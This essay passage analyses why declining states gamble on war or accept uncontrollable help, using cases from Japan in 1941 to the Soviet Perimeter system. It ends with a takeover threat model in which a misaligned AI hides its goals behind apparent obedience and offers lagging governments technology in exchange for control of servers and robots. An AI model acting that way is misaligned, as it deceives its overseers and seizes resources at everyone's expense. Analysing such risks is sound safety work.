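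On 26 July President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Britain and the Dutch supported him, and Japan could no longer buy the oil it needed. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a study that former Japanese officers prepared for the US Army after the war, describes this as a complete surprise to the government and the high command. They had expected to take Indochina and go on negotiating.

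Three days later Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the board that planned the war economy, called for a final decision without hesitation. He believed the blockade would cause Japan to collapse within two years. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, was just as gloomy but drew the opposite conclusion, advising that Japan abandon its alliance with Germany and Italy and come to terms with the United States. He told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war and that he doubted Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time.

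On 6 September the leaders agreed to continue the talks while preparing for war, and to decide on war if the talks had no prospect of success by early October. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoye did not think this committed him to fight, but the war minister, General Hideki Tojo, thought it did. On 24 September the two chiefs of staff demanded a decision by 15 October. They argued that every day's delay increased Japan's disadvantage because the Americans were arming, and that Japan had to finish most of its southern campaign by mid-March in case the Soviet Union attacked in the north.

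Nagano signed that letter, and on 7 October he told his army counterpart that he could not agree to prolong hopeless negotiations. His estimate of American strength had not improved since July. He now argued that Japan could still win a war but was getting weaker while its enemy got stronger. Japan's fleet was about 70% as large as the American one in late 1941, and Japanese planners expected the huge American building programme to reduce that to about 30% by 1944.

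Konoye made a last attempt at compromise on 12 October. The navy minister would not commit himself, and Tojo refused to withdraw troops from China. Two days later Konoye urged Tojo to give in temporarily to avoid a war with the United States. Tojo refused again, and Konoye resigned. Tojo succeeded him with instructions from the emperor to reconsider the whole question without regard to the decision of 6 September.

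The new cabinet and the high command spent the last week of October reviewing the estimates. Suzuki's oil forecast, in millions of tons, assumed Japan would quickly capture the southern oilfields and started from a reserve of 8.4 million tons. The consumption column is calculated from his other figures.

| Year of war | New production | Implied consumption | Reserve at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
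| First | 0.85 | 6.70 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.15 |
| Third | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

Even if the plan worked, Japan would end the second year with about eleven days' supply. But Suzuki expected that if Japan waited until March to attack, demand would exceed supply by the middle of the second year, after which Japan could not keep fighting. He also assumed that shipyards could replace the ships Japan lost, which turned out to be badly wrong.

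On 5 November another conference before the emperor set the start of the war for early December, unless the talks succeeded by midnight on 1 December. In its last proposal, Japan offered to move its troops out of southern Indochina in return for oil and a free hand in China. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, thought that accepting would be virtually an American surrender. The Japanese fleet sailed for Hawaii on 26 November. The University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Following the Imperial Conference, December 1, 1941* is two sentences long and gives the failure of the negotiations as the reason for war.

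Morton explains that Japan's planners meant to seize the oil, fortify a ring of islands and negotiate from there. They did not think they could conquer the United States, and even this plan was a long shot. In *The Iron Dice* (2024), the political scientist Dominic Tierney recounts that a report that autumn put Japan's war production at a tenth of America's. The army did not dispute the figure, but ordered every copy destroyed.

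The argument for acting before it was too late closely resembles the model, except that the oil shortage was the result of American policy, which Washington could reverse. It offered to do so if Japan gave up its conquests. Some of the commitment problem remained, since the United States could have cut off the oil again and demanded more once Japan had withdrawn. But Tojo's objection in October was mainly that the army would not leave China. Japan's leaders faced a choice between war and decline only because they had ruled out giving up an empire, and a more generous exit offer would not have made them any more willing to do that. The growth of the American fleet was a more genuine case of the commitment problem, since it would have continued even after a deal on oil.

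### Were Japan's leaders afraid for their own lives?

Some Japanese leaders in 1941 had reason to fear assassination. Naval officers had murdered a prime minister in 1932. In February 1936 young army officers seized the centre of Tokyo and killed the finance minister and two other senior figures. Tierney suggests that the memory of 1936 made leaders afraid of looking weak in 1941. On 14 August 1941 a nationalist shot and badly wounded Kiichiro Hiranuma, a member of Konoye's cabinet.

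Emperor Hirohito told his aides in 1946 that if he had vetoed the war, there would have been a coup and he might have been killed. The Allies were then deciding whether to try him, so he had good reason to say he had been powerless. The navy minister's silence in October 1941 is better evidence of pressure, though he may have feared the army's contempt or the loss of the navy's budget more than assassination.

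These leaders risked punishment for making peace, whereas the leader in a typical exit deal fears punishment after losing. The threat also came from their own side, as it did for Hitler's ministers. An American promise of asylum would have marked them as traitors.

Konoye's resignation is a partial test of whether a safe exit would have changed the outcome. He left office unharmed in October, and nobody punished him for having wanted a compromise. The talks continued under Tojo, on terms no more acceptable to Washington, and Japan was at war seven weeks later. Personal fear probably silenced some doubters, but it does not explain why the army wanted war, or why a new cabinet that had to reconsider the question from the beginning reached the same decision.

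### Germany, Austria-Hungary and the fear of Russia

German leaders in 1914 had even less to fear personally. The Kaiser had inherited his throne, and the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, served at his pleasure. When Bethmann lost office in 1917, he retired to his country estate. Yet in July 1914, after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, he encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia, knowing this might mean war with Russia and France.

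Russia was planning to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40% by 1917 and was building railways that would bring its troops to the German border much faster. German strategy relied on defeating France before Russia was ready, so these changes could make the war plan useless within three years. In the months before the crisis, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the foreign minister that Germany should fight a preventive war while it could still win. Bethmann conceded in 1917 that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense".

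Russia could have promised not to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but the promise would have been hard to believe. By 1917 Russia would have been strong enough to break it, and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept a bolder Russian policy in the region. Neither side seriously proposed such a deal.

Historians disagree about how much this fear mattered. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders wanted to dominate the continent and used the crisis to do so. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the blame among leaders in several capitals, none of whom grasped what they were risking. The crisis does not fit the idea of a deliberate preventive war well, because Bethmann hoped at first that Russia would stand aside while Austria-Hungary won a short local war. If Germany's main aim had been to fight Russia before 1917, a success in the Balkans without Russian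 involvement would not have achieved it.

Tierney adds that Germany chose peace in 1905, when it had a much better opportunity for war because Japan had just beaten Russia and France had no effective ally. Fear of Russia's growth was therefore not enough to cause a war. It probably made German leaders more willing in 1914 to take a risk they had declined nine years earlier, and made Moltke more eager to fight once the crisis had begun.

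Another explanation makes Germany look more like a shared-fate regime. The Social Democrats had become the largest party in the German parliament in 1912, and some historians argue that the landowners and officers around the Kaiser hoped a victory would save their position at home. But Bethmann told a Bavarian diplomat in June 1914 that a war would strengthen the Social Democrats and topple many thrones.

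Austria-Hungary's leaders feared that their state would break up. Its army chief, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, had urged war against Serbia more than twenty times in 1913 alone, because he thought Serbian nationalism would pull the empire's South Slavs away. After the archduke's murder he wrote to the woman he loved that the struggle would be hopeless, but that so old a monarchy and army could not perish without glory. That is closer to a cause-driven leader's thinking than to a calculation about p1. The Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, opposed an attack for two weeks before he gave way, so the prospect of decline did not at first persuade every leader to go to war.

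### How war comes to look inevitable

Tierney offers a psychological reason why such leaders come to feel they have no choice. He defines fatalism as the belief that one has little or no power to direct events. People usually exaggerate their control over good outcomes. In one experiment, participants pressed a button that was only loosely connected to a light, and those whose light came on often were the most likely to think they controlled it. People tend to understate their control over bad outcomes, because they need not feel guilty if they had no choice.

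He expects fatalism to be strongest in autocracies and when a costly war seems close. An autocrat who controls everything cannot easily blame a parliament or a coalition partner for a disaster, so he blames fate, God or the enemy. Fewer people around him are free to disagree, too. In early July 1914, Bethmann thought he could contain the crisis, but by the end of the month he spoke of a fate greater than human power hanging over Europe. In Tokyo in the autumn of 1941, one official compared Japan to a fish in a pond that was slowly draining.

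The same leaders stayed confident and inventive about how to fight, but they showed much less ingenuity in looking for a way to avoid the war. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto opposed war with the United States, but once he accepted that it was likely, he planned the attack on Pearl Harbor in great detail. His staff studied a British raid on the Italian fleet and fitted torpedoes with wooden fins so they would run in shallow water.

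In the model, fatalism is dangerous for a declining state because a government that thinks war is certain sees no point in asking for concessions. If it expects to keep only a share of 0.6 this year instead of the whole benefit, the break-even value of p1 rises from 0.55 to about 0.594, so a decline of less than one percentage point is enough to make it fight. Even the slow decline that yearly concessions had kept from causing war now leads to it.

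Tierney tests his theory by comparing Germany with Britain in 1914 and Japan with the United States in 1941. British and American leaders also expected a terrible war but kept looking for ways to prevent it, and may have overestimated their influence. However, in each pair the autocracy was also the country that feared decline and struck first. Two comparisons cannot show whether its leaders were fatalistic because they were autocrats or because their options were worse. Leaders who had already chosen war would also find it comforting to call it inevitable. Tierney replies that they talked this way in private too, which makes a deliberate excuse unlikely, but they could still have been deceiving themselves.

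If he is right, the last days of a crisis are the worst time to rely on threats. A threat may frighten a leader who thinks he still has a choice, but it confirms a fatalistic leader's belief that he has none.

### Most declining powers pull back

Germany and Japan are famous partly because their gambles were so destructive. In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), the political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent looked instead at every great power that fell behind after 1870. They counted a power as in acute decline if another great power overtook it in total economic output and stayed ahead for at least five years. This gave them 18 cases. They checked what each power did about its military spending, the size of its forces, its alliances and its disputes with other states.

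The declining power retrenched in at least 11 of the 18 cases, and perhaps as many as 15, cutting commitments and spending instead of fighting to keep its position. The range is wide because some powers cut back in one area while expanding in another. Six of the 15 later regained their rank, while none of the powers that refused to retrench did. MacDonald and Parent also found that powers in faster decline tended to cut back more.

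Britain is a good example. The United States overtook it in the 1870s and Germany in 1908. In 1901 Britain let the Americans build and control a canal across Central America, and in 1902 it allied with Japan, which allowed it to keep fewer ships in the Pacific. It settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and brought battleships home to face Germany. Britain still entered the war of 1914 despite this retrenchment, but it did not start the war to stop Germany's rise.

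The finding about speed seems to contradict Powell, who argues that rapid shifts are the dangerous ones. This may be because a ranking by output shows a decline only after it has happened, while a preventive war depends on a decline that a government expects. In 1914 Germany feared the army Russia would have by 1917, and in 1941 Japan feared running out of oil. Neither fear would show up as a drop in the ranking. The study is therefore good evidence about how states react to falling behind economically, but weaker evidence about how they react to sudden changes in military strength.

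William Thompson also objected, in a published exchange with MacDonald and Parent, that total output is a poor measure of a great power's standing, since a large but backward economy can look strong. Several of the cases also come from the nuclear age, when a preventive war against another great power would have been nearly suicidal. Dale Copeland reads the longer record differently in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), arguing that the biggest wars typically begin with a state that is still the strongest military power but expects a deep and unavoidable decline.

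Both can be right if declining powers usually retrench but the exceptions cause most of the damage. Between three and seven of the 18 powers did not clearly retrench, and most powers that hold on to their commitments do not start a preventive war either. Probably well under a quarter of declining great powers gamble on one.

### What separates the gamblers from the rest

Britain could give way to the United States in the Caribbean without making itself less safe. Concessions are much harder when they strengthen the rival for the next round of bargaining. Powell treats this as a commitment problem, because giving up a mountain pass or province that greatly affects the odds of winning a war invites further demands. Japan's army saw China as such a territory, the source of the materials it would need against its next enemy.

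Kyle Haynes has argued that declining states pull back more readily where a capable state with similar aims can replace them. Britain, for example, left much of the western hemisphere to the United States and part of the Pacific to Japan. Germany had no such replacement in 1914, because its only dependable ally, Austria-Hungary, was declining faster than Germany was.

A state that can still defend its own territory has less to fear from falling behind. The clearest case is the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced a cut of 500,000 troops in December 1988 and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall the next year. Because the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, nobody could invade it however weak its economy became. In the model, such weapons keep p1 from falling below a minimum, at least for the territory a state cares about most.

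Gorbachev's retreat also shows that retrenchment can put a leader in danger from his own side. Hardliners in the army, the secret police and his own government tried to overthrow him in August 1991. The coup failed within three days, but the Soviet Union broke up that December. He lived mostly in Moscow until his death in 2022, and nobody put him on trial. Leaders who pull back may well want protection from their own side, and a guarantee could help provide it. This would help a leader who already preferred retrenchment, but it wouldn't give him a reason to prefer it.

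Military planners had more influence over policy in Germany and Japan than in Britain. In July 1914 the British cabinet did not consult its service chiefs, whereas an Austrian minister wondered whether Moltke or Bethmann was governing Germany. Officers plan for the worst and watch the balance of forces closely, so they notice a closing opportunity sooner than civilians and may exaggerate it.

A state may also have reason to attack when it is not declining. Powell notes that deterring a rival year after year is expensive, so a state may prefer to fight one war now if that would cost less than arming for ever. Cheap and reliable defences therefore make peace more attractive even between states whose relative strength is not changing.

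### Limits on a rival's growth

A rising state can sometimes calm its rival by giving up some of its new strength or making that strength hard to use. This works better than a promise of restraint because it raises p1. It may also serve the rising state's interest if the rival would otherwise attack before the rise is complete.

Japan accepted such a bargain twenty years before Pearl Harbor. After the First World War the United States was building a battle fleet that Japan could not match, and Japan was spending nearly half its national budget on its armed forces. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five tons allowed the United States. The United States also agreed not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, which made it harder for the American fleet to fight near Japan. Tomosaburo Kato, the Japanese navy minister who negotiated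 the treaty, reasoned that an unlimited race would leave Japan further behind. Many of his officers hated the ratio, and at the end of 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, but by then the treaty had slowed the race for more than a decade.

After 1945 France feared that West Germany would recover and dominate Europe again. In 1951 France, West Germany and four neighbours agreed to place their coal and steel industries under a common authority, so that no member could secretly build up the industries it would need for a war. When West Germany rearmed in the mid-1950s, it promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and Britain promised to keep troops on the continent. American forces also stayed, and were probably the most important part of the arrangement, because they could have stopped Germany from breaking its promise and also protected France from the Soviet Union.

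The Soviet Union made a similar bargain as it declined. In the September 1990 treaty that settled German reunification, Germany agreed to limit its armed forces to 370,000 and again gave up nuclear weapons. The treaty also barred the allies from stationing foreign troops in the former East Germany. Germany paid much of the cost of sending Soviet soldiers home. These written limits have largely held. Western officials also talked that year about not extending NATO, the American-led alliance, to the east, but no treaty promised this for the rest of Eastern Europe, and NATO began admitting countries there in 1999. Russian leaders have complained about the expansion ever since.

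Limits of this kind depend on seeing what the rival is doing. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that economic growth rarely shifts power fast enough to provoke a preventive war, but a decision to build new weapons can. If the declining state can see the weapons programme, the threat of an attack may be enough to deter it. The danger of war is greatest when the declining state suspects a programme but cannot check. Battleships took years to build in the open, but uranium plants, germ laboratories and powerful AI systems are much harder to inspect.

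Iran's nuclear agreement of 2015 shows that inspection is not always enough. Iran accepted strict limits on its enriched uranium, and international inspectors repeatedly found that it was complying. In 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States, partly because the most important limits would expire after ten or fifteen years. Iran then expanded its programme well beyond the old limits, and Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. The agreement had only postponed the shift in power, and governments that feared what Iran would do afterwards did not think the delay was worth the concessions.

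## Have losing sides accepted help they could not control?

A desperate government that launches a last offensive is gambling, but it keeps full command of its own forces. If it recklessly empowered AI, it would also give up control of something dangerous. No historical case matches this exactly, but several losing or frightened states have had to decide whether to use a weapon, an ally or a machine whose effects they could not contain, and only some of them took the risk.

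### Germany's submarine decision of 1917

At the end of 1916 the German army was holding its lines, but its enemies had more people and more money, and the British blockade was cutting off food and fuel. The navy wanted to use its submarines to blockade Britain in return. The laws of war required a warship to stop a merchant ship, search it and see its crew to safety before sinking it. As Gay (2026) explains in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats*, submarine captains hated this rule because a surfaced submarine was easy to ram or shell, and some harmless-looking British merchant ships carried hidden guns. Unrestricted submarine warfare meant sinking every ship near Britain without warning, including neutral ones. Hundreds of Americans had already died in submarine attacks, and Germany had repeatedly backed down when the United States protested.

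In *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare (December 22, 1916)*, the chief of the naval staff, Holtzendorff (1916), based his case on shipping estimates. He calculated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain, of which a little over 3 million were neutral. He predicted that submarines would sink 600,000 tons a month and frighten away at least two fifths of the neutral ships. After five months, Britain would have lost 3 million tons to sinkings and 1.2 million because neutral ships stayed away, about 39% of the total. A campaign under the old rules would achieve less than half as much. Harvests had also failed in much of the world, so Britain would have to fetch grain from as far away as Australia, tying up another 720,000 tons.

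Holtzendorff concluded that Britain would ask for peace within five months. He thought war with the United States so serious that Germany should do everything to avoid it, short of giving up the weapon he expected to bring victory. He argued that American troops could not cross the Atlantic in large numbers without ships, and that the United States would probably make peace when Britain did.

Holtzendorff had calculated the tonnage carefully, and his forecast of the sinkings was good. The submarines met or exceeded the promised rate for several months, and in April 1917 they sank about 860,000 tons. But he had only guessed how the British government would react to the losses, and it did not ask for peace. It rationed food and, over the navy's objections, made merchant ships sail in protected convoys, after which the losses fell. The United States declared war on 6 April, provoked by the sinkings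 and by a German offer of alliance to Mexico.

A German parliamentary inquiry of 1920, which Gay reprints, describes how the decision was reached. On 8 January 1917 the military leaders agreed to have the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, replaced if he refused to cooperate. He gave way the next day, although he later said he had considered the decision disastrous. President Wilson was trying to arrange peace talks at the time, and his adviser Edward House had asked for Germany's terms in confidence. Berlin had the request by 3 January and sent an evasive answer on the 7th. The inquiry found that the men who met on 9 January did not discuss Wilson's effort.

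Wilson might well have failed, since the Allies had just rejected a German peace offer. But Germany would have gained a great deal by waiting. Revolution broke out in Russia in March, and if Germany had still been at peace with the United States, it could have fought a weakened alliance. Nobody in Berlin could have known this in January, and Holtzendorff had told his colleagues that this was their last opportunity, which made waiting look like the most dangerous choice.

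### Whose ruin did the Germans fear?

Goemans (2000), in *War and Punishment*, traces such decisions to what rulers expect to happen to them at home after a defeat. In his account, a democratic leader who accepts a moderate defeat usually loses only an election, and a dictator can rely on the police to stay in power. The rulers of mixed regimes, which shut much of the population out of power but cannot fully repress it, may face severe punishment even after a moderate defeat, so they have little more to lose by fighting on.

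Germany had an elected parliament, but the Kaiser chose the chancellor, and voting rules in Prussia, its largest state, gave the rich far more weight. Goemans argues that the men who ran this system feared the public would overturn it if years of sacrifice ended in a disappointing peace. In the earlier model, suppose victory is worth 100 to a ruler and total defeat nothing. If he values a moderate defeat at 50, he needs a better than even chance of victory to fight on. If he expects a moderate defeat to ruin him and values it at only 10, a chance of just over one in ten is enough.

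The rival explanation is that they feared for the state. Holtzendorff wrote that he was acting because a war of general exhaustion would end disastrously for Germany, and the blockade made this easy to believe. *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, a journal article on the submarine campaign, reports that four years of blockade cut Germany's stock of pigs by 77%, and that the German health office blamed the blockade for 730,000 deaths. Holtzendorff's memorandum does not rule out more selfish motives, because an admiral would be unlikely to mention them in an official paper.

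Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg and his deputy, Erich Ludendorff, pressed hard for the campaign, though both were so popular that they had less to fear than any civilian. Bethmann, who was in danger of losing his post, had opposed it. Fear for the country, or for a social order the officers shared, explains these positions better than fear of personal punishment does. Fear for the state was probably the main motive, strengthened by the leaders' expectation that they would share its fate.

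A safe exit for the Kaiser or his ministers would therefore have changed very little. An acceptable peace for Germany might have changed the decision, and Wilson was the only person who could have arranged one. No foreign government could have promised the Prussian elite that German voters would let it keep its privileges.

The case is also only a partial test of accepting uncontrolled help, because submarine captains obeyed orders and Germany could have recalled them at any time. But Germany could not reverse the United States' entry into the war.

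### The train that carried Lenin

Lenin was closer to an ally that Germany could not control. After the tsar fell in March 1917, Russia's new government kept fighting Germany. Lenin, the leader of the Bolsheviks, a revolutionary socialist party, wanted to end the war, but he was stuck in Zurich and the Allies would not help him get home. In April, Germany let him and about thirty others cross its territory by train. A Swiss socialist dealt with the German officials on the way, and nobody checked the passengers' passports, so that Lenin could deny being a German agent. Germany also sent the Bolsheviks money, though historians disagree about how much it mattered.

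Lenin had never hidden that he wanted revolution in every country at war, including Germany. German officials wanted Russia out of the war and put off dealing with his other plans. The Bolsheviks seized power in November and agreed to an armistice in December. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the armistice ended Germany's two-front war and let it concentrate on an offensive in the west in spring 1918, which failed partly because of American forces. Germany's gamble on submarine warfare had brought those forces into the war.

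Germany kept a good deal of power over the Bolsheviks. When they refused to sign a peace treaty in February 1918, the German army resumed its advance and forced them to accept harsher terms. But Germany still had to keep roughly a million soldiers in the east. Soviet diplomats in Berlin gave money to German revolutionaries until the government expelled them in November 1918, a few days before the Kaiser fled. Defeat and hunger did far more than Russian money to cause the German revolution. Ludendorff later wrote that Lenin's journey had been justified militarily, but that the government should have made sure Germany did not fall as well.

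The motive was again national, so a safe exit for any German leader would not have changed it. Desperation may not even have been necessary. Germany had been paying Russian revolutionaries since 1915, when it was winning in the east, and a confident government might also have put Lenin on a train, because the help cost almost nothing and any harm to Germany seemed far away.

### Why the Confederacy waited until March 1865

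The Confederacy, the southern states that had left the United States to protect slavery, was running out of soldiers by the end of 1863. In January 1864 one of its generals, Cleburne, proposed training a large reserve of enslaved men and promising freedom to every slave who stayed loyal. He assumed that any patriot would rather lose slavery than independence. He argued that armed slaves would be "a thousand fold more dangerous" than unarmed ones, so the Confederacy had to free them beyond question and protect their families to give them a reason to fight on its side. He warned that training would take a long time and the decision might come too late.

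President Jefferson Davis and his cabinet rejected the idea of arming slaves. Davis changed his mind in November 1864, after the fall of Atlanta, and General Robert E. Lee also came to support it. They argued that a victorious Union would abolish slavery anyway, so refusing to arm slaves would not save it.

Many slaveholders still refused. Blight (2012), in a review of Bruce Levine's *Confederate Emancipation*, quotes a brigadier general who would take no more interest in the fight if slavery was to end. Another general, Howell Cobb of Georgia, wrote that if slaves made good soldiers, "our whole theory of slavery is wrong" (*Major-General Howell Cobb to James A. Seddon, January 8, 1865*). Yet in the same letter he said it would be far better to abolish slavery in return for British and French help than to arm slaves. He was therefore defending more than property, and could apparently imagine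 a Confederacy without slavery more easily than one that depended on Black men with guns.

Some opponents had practical reasons. Cobb expected white soldiers to go home if Black men joined the army. Congressman William Porcher Miles had once favoured arming slaves, but his letter in UNC Libraries' *14 January 1865* (2015) shows that he turned against it because he thought they would desert to the Union.

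The Confederate Congress authorised the enlistment of Black soldiers on 13 March 1865, by 40 votes to 37 in the House and 9 to 8 in the Senate. The act, reproduced in the Freedmen and Southern Society Project's *Confederate Law Authorizing the Enlistment of Black Soldiers*, freed nobody and let owners offer their slaves for service. It left the relation between them unchanged unless the owner and the state agreed otherwise. Ten days after the act, the army's regulations also required the recruit's own consent and a written document in which his master gave him the rights of a free man, as far as the master could.

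About 200 Black men had joined the Confederate army in Virginia when Lee surrendered on 9 April, according to Marquette University Law School's *Was There a Confederate Emancipation Proclamation?* (2013). Blight adds that some of them enlisted to run away to Union lines. Levine says in UC Santa Cruz's *New book on startling Confederate policy during Civil War* that most enslaved people doubted the promise of freedom and saw no reason to fight for the Confederacy. Some 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army, whose promise of freedom was much more believable.

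This was shared-fate desperation, since slaveholders expected to lose their wealth and rank together. Offering Davis a safe exit would not have affected the decision about enlisting slaves, because by then he supported it and others were resisting. An offer to the whole group might have mattered more. In February 1865 Lincoln considered paying the slave states $400 million if they stopped fighting, but he dropped the plan when his cabinet opposed it. Davis would probably have refused the offer anyway, because he still insisted on independence.

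The danger in this case was to slaveholders, and the men they proposed to arm had every right to turn against them. The position of those men was nothing like a machine's. The episode shows that a ruling group can refuse help for more than a year, even while losing a war, if accepting it would visibly destroy the order the group is fighting for.

### Nerve agents that Germany never used

By 1944 Germany had made more than 12,000 tons of tabun and a smaller amount of sarin, according to *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*, a scientific review. Both are nerve agents, which can kill within minutes. The Allies had nothing like them, yet Germany surrendered without using them in battle.

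Hitler raised the subject of poison gas in May 1943 with Otto Ambros, the leading chemist of the company that made tabun. Ambros later testified at his trial, in a passage that appears in the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*, that he told Hitler countries with more raw materials could make more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler replied that only Germany had tabun. Ambros said he had good reason to think it was known abroad, because chemists had written about it as early as 1902. He added that other countries could soon make far more of it.

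He was wrong about the Allies, who knew nothing of tabun. HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* reports the chemist Frank Dinan's view that Ambros misled Hitler on purpose. Dinan found no mention of tabun in the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912, and the company's patent was secret. However, Ambros, who went to prison for his company's use of slave labour, had an obvious interest in telling the court how he had discouraged gas warfare. He may also have been mistaken, or have wanted to avoid blame if the Allies retaliated.

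Speer gave a different reason at Nuremberg. In Famous Trials' *Cross-Examination of Albert Speer*, he says sensible army officers thought gas warfare insane because Allied bombers controlled the sky and German cities had no protection. Goebbels, Bormann and the labour leader Robert Ley wanted to use gas. Speer says he stopped the supply of essential chemicals in November 1944, after Hitler told him production must continue. He too was on trial, though he claimed the Allies had themselves found that production slowed and then stopped that winter.

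Historians have suggested other reasons Germany held back from gas warfare. British gas had temporarily blinded Hitler in October 1918, which may have left him with a horror of it. *The Military Conflict*, from the University of Texas at Austin, mentions Göring's explanation that the army relied on horses to move supplies and had no gas masks that fit them. Early in the war, Germany was winning without gas and had few of the newer agents ready to fire.

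It is hard to believe that a personal horror of gas was the main reason Hitler did not use nerve agents, since his regime murdered huge numbers of people in gas chambers. Fear of retaliation fits 1943 and 1944 best, and the false belief that the Allies might have nerve agents would have strengthened it. It fits April 1945 less well, because Hitler's destruction order suggests that he no longer cared what the Allies did to Germans. But by then the Red Army had overrun the main tabun plant, Germany had few aircraft and little fuel, and most officers were thinking about life after the surrender.

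Hitler was driven by a cause, and offering him a safe exit would almost certainly have failed. Such an offer might have mattered more to the people who would have had to make and fire the gas. Speer said he wanted to avoid crimes that the Allies could hold against Germany after the war. That was convenient to say in court, but anyone who expects to live under the victors does have a reason to obstruct orders to use gas. A promise of leniency could strengthen that reason, as long as it excluded anyone who took part in a gas attack.

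### The Soviet machine for retaliation

Some Soviet leaders in the early 1980s feared a surprise nuclear attack, although they were not losing a war. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made it his agency's main objective not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. In late 1983 the United States began placing missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Soviet leaders worried that an attack with these missiles would kill them before they could order a response.

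Their answer was Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. In the usual account, senior officials switch the system on during a crisis, and sensors then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If the system detects explosions and cannot reach the high command, the power to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They can fire command missiles, which transmit launch orders to the rest of the arsenal as they fly over the country. Rijmenants (2010) summarises an interview with Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee adviser, who described the "Dead Hand" as one of two ways to trigger these missiles.

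Soviet designers also considered a version in which no human made the final decision, but by most accounts the leadership did not adopt it. Human judgment mattered because the warning system could be wrong. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. The officers in the Perimeter bunker would have had a harder task than Petrov, with minutes to decide and no superior to ask.

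The system may even have made a nuclear war less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which two Soviet veterans, Valery Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, say that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether a warning was real. This is the builders' favourable account, given many years later. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter the United States, though it could still have calmed Soviet leaders.

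The motive was fear for the state. A safe exit for the leaders was irrelevant because the system was meant for use after they were dead. Lengthening the warning time would have been a better remedy. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1987, when they agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles, including those in West Germany.

### When governments accepted and when they refused

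| Decision | How easily leaders could dismiss the risk | Promised benefit | Threat to the group's own order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine campaign, 1917 | Fairly easily, as American troops would take a year to matter | Victory in five months | None visible | Accepted |
| Lenin's journey, 1917 | Very easily | Russia out of the war | Distant | Accepted |
| Enlisting enslaved men | Hardly at all | More soldiers, after long training | Immediate and obvious | Refused until the last month |
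| Nerve agents | Not easily, with bombers overhead | Uncertain | Destruction of German cities | Not used |
| Perimeter | Fairly easily, as errors seemed unlikely | Assurance of retaliation | Little, with officers still in charge | Accepted with limits |

Governments accepted the danger when they could tell themselves it would never arrive, or would arrive too late to matter. Holtzendorff did not deny that American entry would be serious, but he expected the war to be over first. The promise of a result within five months made the risk easier to dismiss, because Germany had to avoid the danger for only that long, not indefinitely. Nobody could argue this way about Allied bombers in 1944, because they were already attacking.

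The threat to the group's own order seems to have mattered more than how desperate the group was. In the winter of 1864–65 the Confederacy was in far worse trouble than Germany was when it chose submarine warfare, yet it hesitated much longer. But five famous cases cannot establish a rule, especially since their outcomes were known before anyone looked for a pattern. The cases also differ in many other ways, such as who had to agree. The Confederate plan needed the votes of a congress and the consent of slaveholders, while a few men at a military headquarters decided on submarine warfare in a day.

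### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Submarines and nerve agents have no aims, and the danger of using them came from how the enemy would respond. Lenin had published his aims. Cleburne knew what enslaved men wanted and proposed to give it to them. A misaligned AI, by contrast, might appear perfectly obedient while pursuing goals that nobody has identified, so a government would not know what to guard against or what to offer.

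Lack of time also protected people in these cases, but it might not with AI. The Confederacy changed its mind with only four weeks left to recruit and train an army. A losing government that already had a capable AI system could connect it to weapons or a power grid much faster than that, so refusing until the final month would protect people much less.

An AI system could also look like a harmless tool to the ruling group. It would not ask for the vote or march armed through the capital, and generals could keep their titles while it made more and more of their decisions. The ruling group would then not have the fear that held back the slaveholders. But officers who expected software to replace them might resist it to protect their careers, as soldiers have resisted other changes.

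Germany could send its army back into Russia when Lenin's government refused to sign a treaty, but a state that had handed its weapons to an AI might have no separate force to take them back. It might also have fewer people like Speer, who could obstruct the use of nerve agents only because making and using them took the cooperation of many chemists, officials and soldiers. Perimeter's designers kept a few officers between the sensors and the missiles, and governments now have to decide whether to do the same when they use AI in nuclear command.

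## Would a state falling behind give power to AI it does not trust?

The idea that a misaligned AI might seek help from desperate governments dates to about 2016, when Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Lukas Gloor, included it in a list of ways an AI smarter than people might gain power. In one sentence, Gloor imagined the AI approaching foreign governments, ideally ones with little to lose and a lot to gain, and promising to help them dominate the world if they gave it access to all their strategic resources. He did not discuss whether any government would agree.

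Gloor also argued that the closer the competition between teams building advanced AI, the more reason each team has to give its own system risky access to resources and hope that the system turns out to be aligned. This could happen even if no AI offered anyone a deal.

### The offer and the objection

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Carl Shulman reasoned that if the great powers distrust each other too much to be careful with AI, those that are behind may be willing to trade a great deal for the most advanced capabilities. A misaligned AI could offer them technology to catch up in return for server farms and robots under its control. If the United States and its allies were ahead, the AI might approach North Korea, or even China or Russia.

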